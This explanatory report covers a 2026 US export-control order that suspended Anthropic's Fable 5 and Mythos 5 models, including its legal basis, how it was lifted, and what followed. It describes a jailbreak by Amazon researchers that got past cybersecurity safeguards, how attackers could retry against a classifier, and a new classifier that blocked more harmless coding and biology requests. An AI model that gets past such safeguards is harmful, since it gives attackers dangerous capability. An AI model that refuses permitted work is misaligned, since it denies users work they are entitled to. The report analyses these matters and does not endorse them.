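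The argument would be stronger if someone had already misused the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. According to Nolan, officials suspected that the China-linked group had already used it, but they have produced no evidence. Anthropic could search its stored traffic for other people using the jailbreak, but it did not say in its June 30 post whether it had found any.

The precautionary case has no obvious stopping point. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cited, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no current model has them. AI Village, which has run public events at the DEF CON security conference to demonstrate how guardrails fail, shared Lutnick's concern that determined attackers can get past them. But its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) called this a basic limitation of all language models and said the government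 could never consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance. Officials could answer that they would apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos. Even then, they would need some way to tell a small failure from a large one, or every such model would be off the market within days of its release.

Amazon has said little about the finding. Its fullest statement is AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, published on June 30 by Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business. She wrote that the guardrails' most important job was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve them. She said the latest version gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. Herzog did not describe the original finding, say how serious Amazon had thought it was, or dispute Anthropic's comparison.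 In the same statement, she announced that Amazon's cloud customers would soon have Fable 5 again.

CAISI was the best-placed judge. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act. This is possible because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But the quoted words are Anthropic's, and the company did not say when CAISI tested the original version or what the tests involved.

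CAISI has not published its own account, although both Anthropic and the head of BIS have cited the agency in their own defense. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that, days after the June 2 executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, which may explain the lack of public findings.

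## Did export control law cover the use of a model on Anthropic's own servers?

Export control law probably did not cover this use under the rules in force in June 2026, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, and export law very likely covers Fable 5's weights. But customers never received the weights. They sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, and for years BIS had not treated that kind of remote use as an export.

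### Items, exports and releases

BIS uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control products with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a chapter of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), authorizes these regulations.

The regulations apply to items, which can be commodities, software or technology. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as the design drawings for a jet engine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States is subject to the regulations, and so are American items abroad. Published information and software are exempt.

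An item can be subject to the rules without needing a license. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an item needs a license usually depends on its entry, its destination and its recipient. Items that are subject to the rules but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can mostly be exported without a license.

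The first kind of export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". The second, the deemed export, is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Deemed exports do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. A company in Texas can therefore let a foreign employee run a finished program without making a deemed export, but showing her the source code would be one.

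A release occurs only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes technology or source code to a foreign person in speech or writing.

An "is informed" letter can add a license requirement even for an item that is not on the control list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

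### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick sent his letter privately, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. According to the Harvard Law Review blog post *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the statute. Some of the best-known legal commentary came out before June 16 and relies on guesses about which provisions he cited.

Section 744.22, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, lets officials require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an American item will end up with a foreign military intelligence agency, such as Russia's GRU. The rule covers the agencies of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as those of a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea.

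A model that writes working exploits would interest the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using this provision to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

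Commerce could answer that a control limited to Russia could be evaded, because a Russian officer can open an account in Portugal under a false name. That is a real problem, but nearly every online product has it, and if it were enough to justify a broader control, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have very little effect.

BIS reviews license applications under Section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which also made the license procedure in Lutnick's letter less useful than it looked. A Canadian hospital applying to regain access to Fable 5, for example, would have faced that presumption.

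The other provision, section 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and lists informing a person of a license requirement as an example. But it applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. Under the U.S. Code, that process must include a public notice and comment period.

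The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. Kessler's point that "is informed" letters need no interagency sign-off doesn't answer their question, because section 4817 has its own requirement. Section 4817 was the weaker of the two provisions unless the government had already identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology.

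### Weights, answers or access

Both provisions control exports of an item, so Commerce also needed to show that Anthropic was exporting one. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* for the legal site Lawfare the day before the letter became public. He distinguished three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use was an export.

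Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Sending them to a data center in Singapore would be an export, and giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic access to the files in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But Mayer Brown points out that technology has to be necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and that Lutnick did not identify the item.

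The larger problem is that a control on the weights would not have affected customers, since the weights stayed on the servers when people used Fable 5. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the safeguards.

If Fable 5 explains how to build a hacking tool, the explanation may itself be "technology" under the regulations, because it is information necessary to develop or use something they control. Under this theory, there is no need to argue over whether a release took place, because the user plainly receives the answer.

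This argument is hard to square with the letter, which required a license for the two models and did not mention their answers. The Harvard Law Review post adds that Lutnick did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. Most of what Fable 5 wrote also had nothing to do with hacking. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them. The legal case would then depend on the same disputed question as the security case, which is how far Amazon's jailbreak could have gone.

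Commerce seems to have meant access to the model, which is the hardest reading to reconcile with the regulations. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

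Under the regulations, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is or isn't subject to the rules, and these opinions predate chatbots that can write exploits. But their reasoning applies well to Fable 5, since a customer sees no more of the model's inner workings than a user of online accounting software sees of its source code.

The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency regulate foreign remote access to controlled American technology, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. The bill is only suggestive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

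The Harvard Law Review post also relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The comparison is a little loose, since BIS had in mind people who could have looked at technology but perhaps never did, while Fable 5's customers were using the model. The rule's reasoning is more useful, because a release has to reveal the technology and ordinary use of Fable 5 did not reveal the weights.

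The best reply to that is based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, Commerce could argue that access gives the technology away gradually. The Harvard Law Review post responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to source code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so at most it would justify limits on bulk use, not on ordinary requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

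Commerce might have a stronger argument under a December 2024 clause on software keys. A key that lets someone use a piece of software needs the same authorization as the software. Business customers connect to Claude with an access key, so the government could argue that giving one to a company in Toronto is legally like sending the model there. However, the clause's drafters seem to have had in mind programs that the customer also receives. The clause would also help less with foreigners inside the United States, where running object code is not a deemed export.

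Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as saying that the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Lutnick's letter required a license to export the models, so if answering a prompt does not export a model, Anthropic needed no license to answer it.

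On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for everyone if it kept the weights in the United States and out of reach of its foreign staff. Trying this would have been reckless, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also urged caution, advising businesses to find out which of their foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly through other software.

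Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, shows that Commerce took the broad view. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the letter expressly waived the license requirement for deemed exports of Mythos 5 to the foreign employees of approved organizations. Those employees would presumably have used the model remotely, so the waiver makes sense only if Commerce thought remote use could be a deemed export.

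### The rule on model weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published an export rule for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule. It added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the control list. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Anthropic's models are closed-weight, meaning that the company keeps the weights private, and a leading model of 2026 would very likely be over the threshold.

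The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and told BIS staff not to enforce it. Strictly speaking, the rule is still in place, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review post both treat it as gone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the rescission as "planned" in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect". The official text of the regulations still contained a section on model weights on August 17, 2026, two months after the order.

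In June 2026, a rule formally in effect probably covered Fable 5's weights, but Commerce had disowned it and had not issued the replacement it promised. Lutnick did not cite the rule and instead sent a letter to one company. Developers therefore lost the main advantage of a listed control, which is that everyone can read the threshold in advance.

Enforcing the rule would not have solved the government's problem, because it covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never received. When BIS decided which part of an AI model to control, it chose the weights. Mayer Brown says the June order would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

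### One request from California

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa in San Jose asks Fable 5 to fix a crash in a payroll program. Her request goes to a server in the United States, and the model sends back corrected code.

| What Commerce is controlling | What she received | Did Anthropic need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | No |
| The answers | Corrected source code | Probably not, because ordinary payroll code needs no license |
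| Access to the model | One use of Fable 5 | Yes on Commerce's apparent view, no if the older cloud opinions apply |

In the middle row, the corrected code is source code that Anthropic has given to a foreign person in the United States. That is probably a deemed export to India, but like countless other exports, it needs no license. If she had used a jailbreak to get a working exploit, the government would have a better argument that the answer was controlled technology, but that argument would not extend to the payroll fix.

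She needed a license before typing anything only under the access reading, regardless of what she meant to ask. Even then, the deemed export would be to India, which is not one of the countries named in section 744.22. To apply that section, Commerce would have to find an unacceptable risk that her use of Fable 5 would benefit, for example, Chinese military intelligence. An American colleague could send the same request and get the same code without any export.

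### The case for the government

Commerce has offered little public legal defense of the order, but a fairly good one is available, starting with the statute rather than the regulations. Under ECRA, export "includes" shipping an item abroad and releasing technology to foreigners in the United States, and the word "includes" can leave room for other things. Congress also told the government to control items regardless of the kind of transaction, and one of the statute's stated purposes is to keep items from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure. A model that can attack company networks falls well within that concern.

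A lawyer for the government could also argue that possession of the weights should not decide the question. On this argument, Mythos 5 is dangerous because of what it does, and someone who can direct it from Moscow gets most of the benefit without holding a copy. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials who wait for proof that a model's abilities are new may act too late. Judges also tend to defer to the executive branch on national security.

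I find no good answer in the regulations to one objection, however.

The statute's definition of export begins with "includes", but the definition in the EAR begins with "means", which normally makes a list complete. The same part of the EAR says it sets out how far Commerce has exercised its authority. Congress may well have allowed Commerce to control remote access, but Commerce had not yet written such control into its rules. Section 744.22 applies only to exports as those rules define them.

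Commerce could have changed the definition fairly quickly. ECRA exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure, so Commerce would not have needed to hold a public comment period. It would only have had to notify two congressional committees in advance and explain its reasons.

### Objections and other powers

The same exemption makes the order hard to fight in court, because it rules out the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let people challenge a federal decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A challenger can still argue that Lutnick exceeded his statutory powers or violated the Constitution. But a judge might give little weight to the main argument in the public debate, that Amazon's finding was too minor to justify a shutdown.

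A challenger could cite parts of the statute. Under it, the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, keep the system "transparent, predictable, and timely", and take into account that one country's controls are less effective on items that are widely available abroad. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could reproduce Amazon's results is relevant to the last point. But these are broad statements of policy, and a court might be unwilling to strike down an order for falling short of them.

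Free speech is the main constitutional issue. The Berman Amendment in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) stops the president from using emergency sanctions to block "informational materials". Section 4813(b) of ECRA applies the same limit to export controls, and section 4817 repeats it for emerging technology, so the Harvard Law Review post appears to be mistaken in describing it as a limit that the EAR lack. It is unclear whether the limit protects Fable 5, because a written answer looks like informational material but the system that produces it looks more like a machine.

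The post also suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt from the rules as published software, since anyone could sign up for it. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic offered the public access to the model but did not publish the software itself. The argument would be weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use.

The government had other powers to consider, but none clearly allowed a worldwide ban on foreign use:

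| Power | Why it might have helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions under IEEPA | Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services | The limit on informational materials, and no equivalent of the one-company letter |
| Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to information technology | It covers services as well as goods | It was designed for imports and concerns foreign adversaries |
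| A temporary entry on the control list | It can cover a new technology while BIS decides how to classify it | It would still control only exports |
| Limits on Americans' support for foreign military intelligence | They cover activities, so access need not be an export | They would not reach ordinary foreign customers |

The Harvard Law Review post considers the sanctions and the executive order shakier than the EAR. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary listing to give all developers a common threshold. The limits on Americans' support come from ECRA itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed extending them to more military and intelligence users. These limits would have addressed the fear in Lutnick's letter quite well if he had wanted only to keep the models from the GRU and its counterparts.

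Phillips-Robins concluded that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law on dangerous models.

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It asked the court to throw out the order as beyond the government's statutory authority and also raised the informational materials argument.

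A week later the government lifted the controls, which gave it grounds to argue that the case was moot. No ruling in the case is publicly known, so Commerce's claim that using a model can count as exporting it remains untested.

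## How were the controls lifted, and what was different about Fable 5 when it returned?

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two letters, on June 26 and June 30, after more than two weeks of talks with Anthropic. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier that blocked the method Amazon's researchers had used. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic announced no other change to the model.

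### Who negotiated

Amodei handled the June 12 calls himself, and they went badly. The next round was more technical. Officials told Axios that three senior Anthropic employees, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, would meet the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. From the start, the talks covered more than Amazon's finding, as the company was also due to see the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about how it would follow the June 2 executive order.

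Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, became the lead negotiator. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*, he took the role instead of Amodei because White House officials distrusted Amodei's public stance on AI safety and his endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024. Lutnick addressed both letters to Brown. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) later called Brown instrumental in repairing the relationship through several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

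Lutnick, who had signed the order, did most of the government's public work to lift it. He led meetings at the G7 summit in mid-June about expanding access to advanced models, while David Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Bessent, who had clashed with Amodei on June 12, also helped calm the dispute.

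Trump's tone also softened. In an interview with Axios (2026) published on June 19, he said he had come away from the G7 thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". But he said Amodei had responded quickly because he faced "tremendous liability", and he did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private companies' work for national defense.

Anthropic was thus bargaining with officials who had threatened to prosecute it. It was also preparing a stock market listing, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered it. The government also had reasons to settle, since security researchers were criticizing the order and investors warned that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. Several outlets attributed the reversal to these pressures,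 but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautioned that this was analysis and not a reason officials had given.

### The June 26 letter

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) broke the news of the first letter. Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in Annex A, which the department has not published. The list had more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including many in the Fortune 500, according to a source quoted in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

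Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to these organizations or their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use it. It still needed one for every other recipient. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

He left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For four days, therefore, Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, was legally available to more than 100 organizations, while Fable 5, which had the safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. This made some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5 and could remove users from the list, whereas anyone with a credit card could sign up for Fable 5.

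The new classifier also cannot have persuaded Lutnick to release Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 ran with its cybersecurity safeguards off. He wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to "address risks associated with" both models, but he did not describe the risks. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, called them undisclosed. Control over the list of users most likely persuaded him, given how worried officials had been about the South Korean company in Project Glasswing, but neither side has confirmed this.

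The waiver for Anthropic's own staff meant that foreign researchers who might help repair Fable 5's safeguards could now at least work with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model.

By June 27, some agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed, according to Axios. Lutnick released Fable 5 three days later.

### The June 30 letter and Anthropic's promises

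In the second letter, Lutnick told Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models", including for deemed exports. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and on commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet those commitments.

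According to a passage quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks in the models and to inform the government of any malicious activity. It had also agreed to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day. They overlap with the letter but are more detailed, and some continue work the company was already doing with the government.

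| Promise | Where | What someone could check | What is left vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Letter | Very little | What counts as a risk, and how soon Anthropic must fix it |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Letter | Whether the two sides are meeting | Whether Anthropic may release a model if officials object |
| Report malicious activity | Letter | Whether Anthropic reported a known attack | How serious the activity must be, and the deadline |
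| Give government partners early access to new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's post | Whether evaluators had a model before its launch | How many days early, and which models advance the frontier enough to qualify |
| Share information about jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic's post | Whether officials get threat reports before publication, and whether Anthropic joins the government's clearinghouse for software flaws | How fast "quickly" is, and which jailbreaks are "significant" |
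| Put staff and computing power into joint research | Anthropic's post | Whether the dedicated teams exist | The amount of computing power |
| Work toward a shared, voluntary industry standard | Anthropic's post | Whether Anthropic contributes tests and tools | Any date, or who has to accept the standard |

The two promises about threat reports and the clearinghouse are the most specific. An official could compare the date a threat report arrived with the date Anthropic published it. An official could also check whether Anthropic takes part in the clearinghouse, which the June 2 executive order set up to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities.

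Early access is nearly as easy to verify for the evaluators who are supposed to get it. Outsiders can verify hardly any of this, and unless CAISI or Anthropic publishes something, they won't know how long testers had a model.

Anthropic's promise to report "any" malicious activity is difficult to apply. People constantly try to misuse popular models, so if Anthropic took the promise literally, it would have to report every blocked request for ransomware. The two sides presumably have a narrower understanding of what Anthropic should report, but they have not made it public.

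Lutnick has said that he may impose the license requirement again if Anthropic breaks an undertaking in the letter. The company named no penalty for breaking the commitments in its own post. The letter's vague wording is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for the government, because Lutnick would decide whether the company had been diligent enough.

Lutnick has commented publicly once so far on whether Anthropic kept its undertakings. Axios reported that when an interviewer asked him in early September whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked." He did not discuss the undertakings individually.

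Anthropic invited other developers to join its work on a jailbreak standard, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not among the first partners it named and suggested that this might reflect distrust between the two companies. The standard would be of limited use to the industry if it left out OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

### What "approve" meant

Anthropic needed no license to offer Fable 5 on June 9. Lutnick imposed a license requirement on June 12 and withdrew it on June 30. He did not grant Anthropic a license, which would usually have come with conditions and an expiry date, and there is no public sign that the company applied for one. The word "re-authorization" is slightly misleading, because the government had never authorized the model before the suspension.

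But Lutnick described it differently in public. In a post on X, quoted by CNA, he said that Commerce and the company had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and so secure "alignment" within the government. "Alignment" here most naturally means agreement among agencies; the Pentagon and the NSA had reportedly still been undecided a few days earlier. Bove instead took it to mean that Fable 5 was aligned with US interests.

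The June 2 executive order said it imposed no approval requirement on new AI models. In practice, Fable 5 could not return until Lutnick agreed, so he did approve its return. But his word "approved" could mislead, because people tend to understand it as they would for a medicine, where a regulator has compared test results with a standard. The June 30 letter supports only the narrower claim that Commerce no longer thought the risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence justified a license requirement.

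It is not obvious what had lowered that risk. A classifier can reduce what foreign intelligence officers get from Fable 5, though it cannot keep them from opening accounts. That reduction is a sensible reason for releasing Fable 5, but it cannot explain why Lutnick also removed the license requirement for Mythos 5.

From June 30, the rules allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to almost any foreign company without asking Commerce. Anthropic did not do so, and wrote in its post that day that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its other American and international partners. Its promise to cooperate on releases seems to have replaced much of the license requirement's function.

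The government has published very little about its review:

- Commerce has not released its new evaluation of the risk, or said what result would have led it to keep the controls.
- CAISI's methods and results in testing the safeguards are not public.
- Neither the Pentagon nor the NSA has said publicly whether it signed off on Fable 5, or what it asked for.
- It is unclear whether officials tested the model on anything besides the technique in Amazon's report.

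If officials tested only for Amazon's technique, their approval covered only the fix for it. Lutnick's phrase suggests they examined the whole model, which would have been a lot of work for 18 days, although Commerce had reportedly also tested Fable 5 before its launch.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognize and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says that it worked closely with the government on the classifier and that the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As before, blocked requests in the app go to Opus 4.8.

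The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and other jailbreaks may succeed much more often. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure or say how much it varied the prompts.

Even for this one technique, attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that catches a prompt once will probably catch it the next time. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get past the classifier, the model may not give enough information to help an attacker. Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days, so its staff could notice someone repeatedly sending the same request.

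The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Almost any classifier involves a trade-off between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. For example, a classifier might score each request by how harmful it looks and block everything above a threshold. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade-off and are not Anthropic's. They assume 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

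| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 10 of 100 | 1,000 (1%) | 8.3% |
| Strict threshold | 1 of 100 | 4,000 (4%) | 2.4% |
| Strict threshold, with a classifier that is better at telling the two apart | 1 of 100 | 500 (0.5%) | 16.5% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 3,000 more harmless ones, or about 333 for each harmful request stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine requests could have done. Most people would accept the inconvenience to users if the requests were for instructions for a working attack on a hospital network, but blocking them would achieve almost nothing if they were for flaws that Opus 4.8 would find anyway.

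In this example, nearly all blocked requests are harmless even at the lenient threshold, because attackers are so rare that 1% of the other users is far more people than 90% of the attackers.

The last row shows how a developer can avoid the trade-off by training a classifier that separates the two groups better. Anthropic retrained its classifier rather than just lowering a threshold, so it might have hoped for some of this improvement. But it reported that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests, which puts the result closer to the second row. It promised to keep refining the classifier to reduce these blocks. Before launch, it had estimated that the classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it gave no updated estimate on June 30.

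Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse, reporting more restrictions on coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had announced. When the classifier is triggered during debugging, the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over, and the user may well feel that Fable 5 itself has become worse. The biology complaints are harder to attribute to the settlement, because Fable 5 already had broad biology classifiers at launch, and Anthropic described the new classifier only as a cybersecurity measure.

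Anthropic also started a HackerOne program to give outside researchers a clear place to report bypasses, so that it would hear about the next one early. The program would not have prevented the June order, because Amazon promptly notified Anthropic and Amazon's chief executive also spoke to officials. Under its new commitments, Anthropic would have to tell the government about a significant jailbreak itself.

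### The terms of return

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 in the Claude app, Claude Code, the workplace tool Claude Cowork and the developer platform. Through July 7, subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use it for up to half of their weekly usage limit. After that, they would have to buy usage credits to use it.

The Next Web reported that the 50% cap would last through July 7 "before returning to full availability". This is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic wrote, because the included use ended on July 7. DeepLearning.AI's article described the limit as 50% of a subscriber's "usage credits", but subscribers buy usage credits once they have used up what their plan includes.

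These terms were a business decision, and neither letter is known to have covered subscriptions. The suspension had cut the two weeks of included use planned at launch to less than four days, and the week in July made up for part of the loss.

Anthropic then postponed the end date twice, first to July 12 and then to July 19. On July 18 it dropped the end date for its more expensive subscriptions. From July 20, all Max and Team Premium plans would include Fable 5, still for up to half of the usage limit. Pro and Team Standard subscribers would pay for it with credits and would get $100 worth to start with. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* says these credits could be spent on any Claude model.

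Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited the change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. This is plausible, since OpenAI released a rival of about the same class that month, and Anthropic was reversing a plan it had justified by a shortage of computing power. People on the $20 Pro plan still had to pay extra. The same division now applies to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

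### Cloud customers and Mythos 5

Many businesses use Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 there "as quickly as possible". Fable 5 was back on Amazon's platform within hours. A tester at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod got an answer from it there at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on July 1 (2:50 a.m. in Washington).

Access returned somewhat unevenly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed in five of Amazon's data center regions, up from two in June, but only requests routed within the United States worked. A worldwide routing option returned errors, as did a separate connection that imitated Anthropic's own interface. The cause was unclear, and none of the error messages mentioned export controls. Google's and Microsoft's customers got access soon afterward.

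Anthropic added a note to its post on July 1 saying that access to both models was "now restored", but did not specify who had Mythos 5. In the post, Anthropic mentions only the US organizations approved on June 26 and describes access for other Glasswing partners as still under discussion with the government. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when the foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5, or whether all of them did.

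### Fewer blocks on later models

Anthropic's next large release, Claude Opus 5, came out on July 24. The company expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene 85% less often than Fable 5's. MINT Research, which reviewed the model's technical report, pointed out that this figure counts only interventions and doesn't show how many of the avoided ones would have been mistakes, or whether the classifiers now miss more harmful requests.

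Opus 5 uses the same kind of two-stage check as Fable 5. The check covers everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The biggest known difference is that Anthropic allows Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Generating exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws can still trigger a switch to Opus 4.8.

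Anthropic moved a whole category of work from blocked to permitted, which is a different remedy from either of those in the illustration above. This change removes many blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security workers more freedom, could also use a less restricted version of Opus 5.

Anthropic also let Opus 5 answer biology questions without a fallback, because it judged the model less dangerous than Fable 5 in that field. When Fable 5 blocked a biology request, Anthropic began sending it to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so people who kept using Fable 5 got a better substitute.

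Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which it could argue justified lighter safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small company networks with weak security once inside. Six weeks after the June 12 order, Anthropic was openly selling a model with that ability and letting it look for flaws in source code. Looking for such flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to make Fable 5 do.

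## Who was affected by the suspension, and what did critics and supporters say?

Customers lost Fable 5 all at once on June 12, but they had used it for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Security teams with access to Mythos 5 lost a stronger tool, and foreign teams waited longest to get it back. The suspension cost Anthropic fairly little money, as far as its accounts show. It probably did more harm to foreign governments' confidence that an American model would stay available.

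### Customers and developers

Anthropic protested that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably how many people had access to Fable 5, and the company has not said how many used it. Data from Ramp, which handles spending for many US businesses, give a better idea of its reach. A month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers used and 11% of what they paid Anthropic, according to figures cited by Tunguz, a technology investor.

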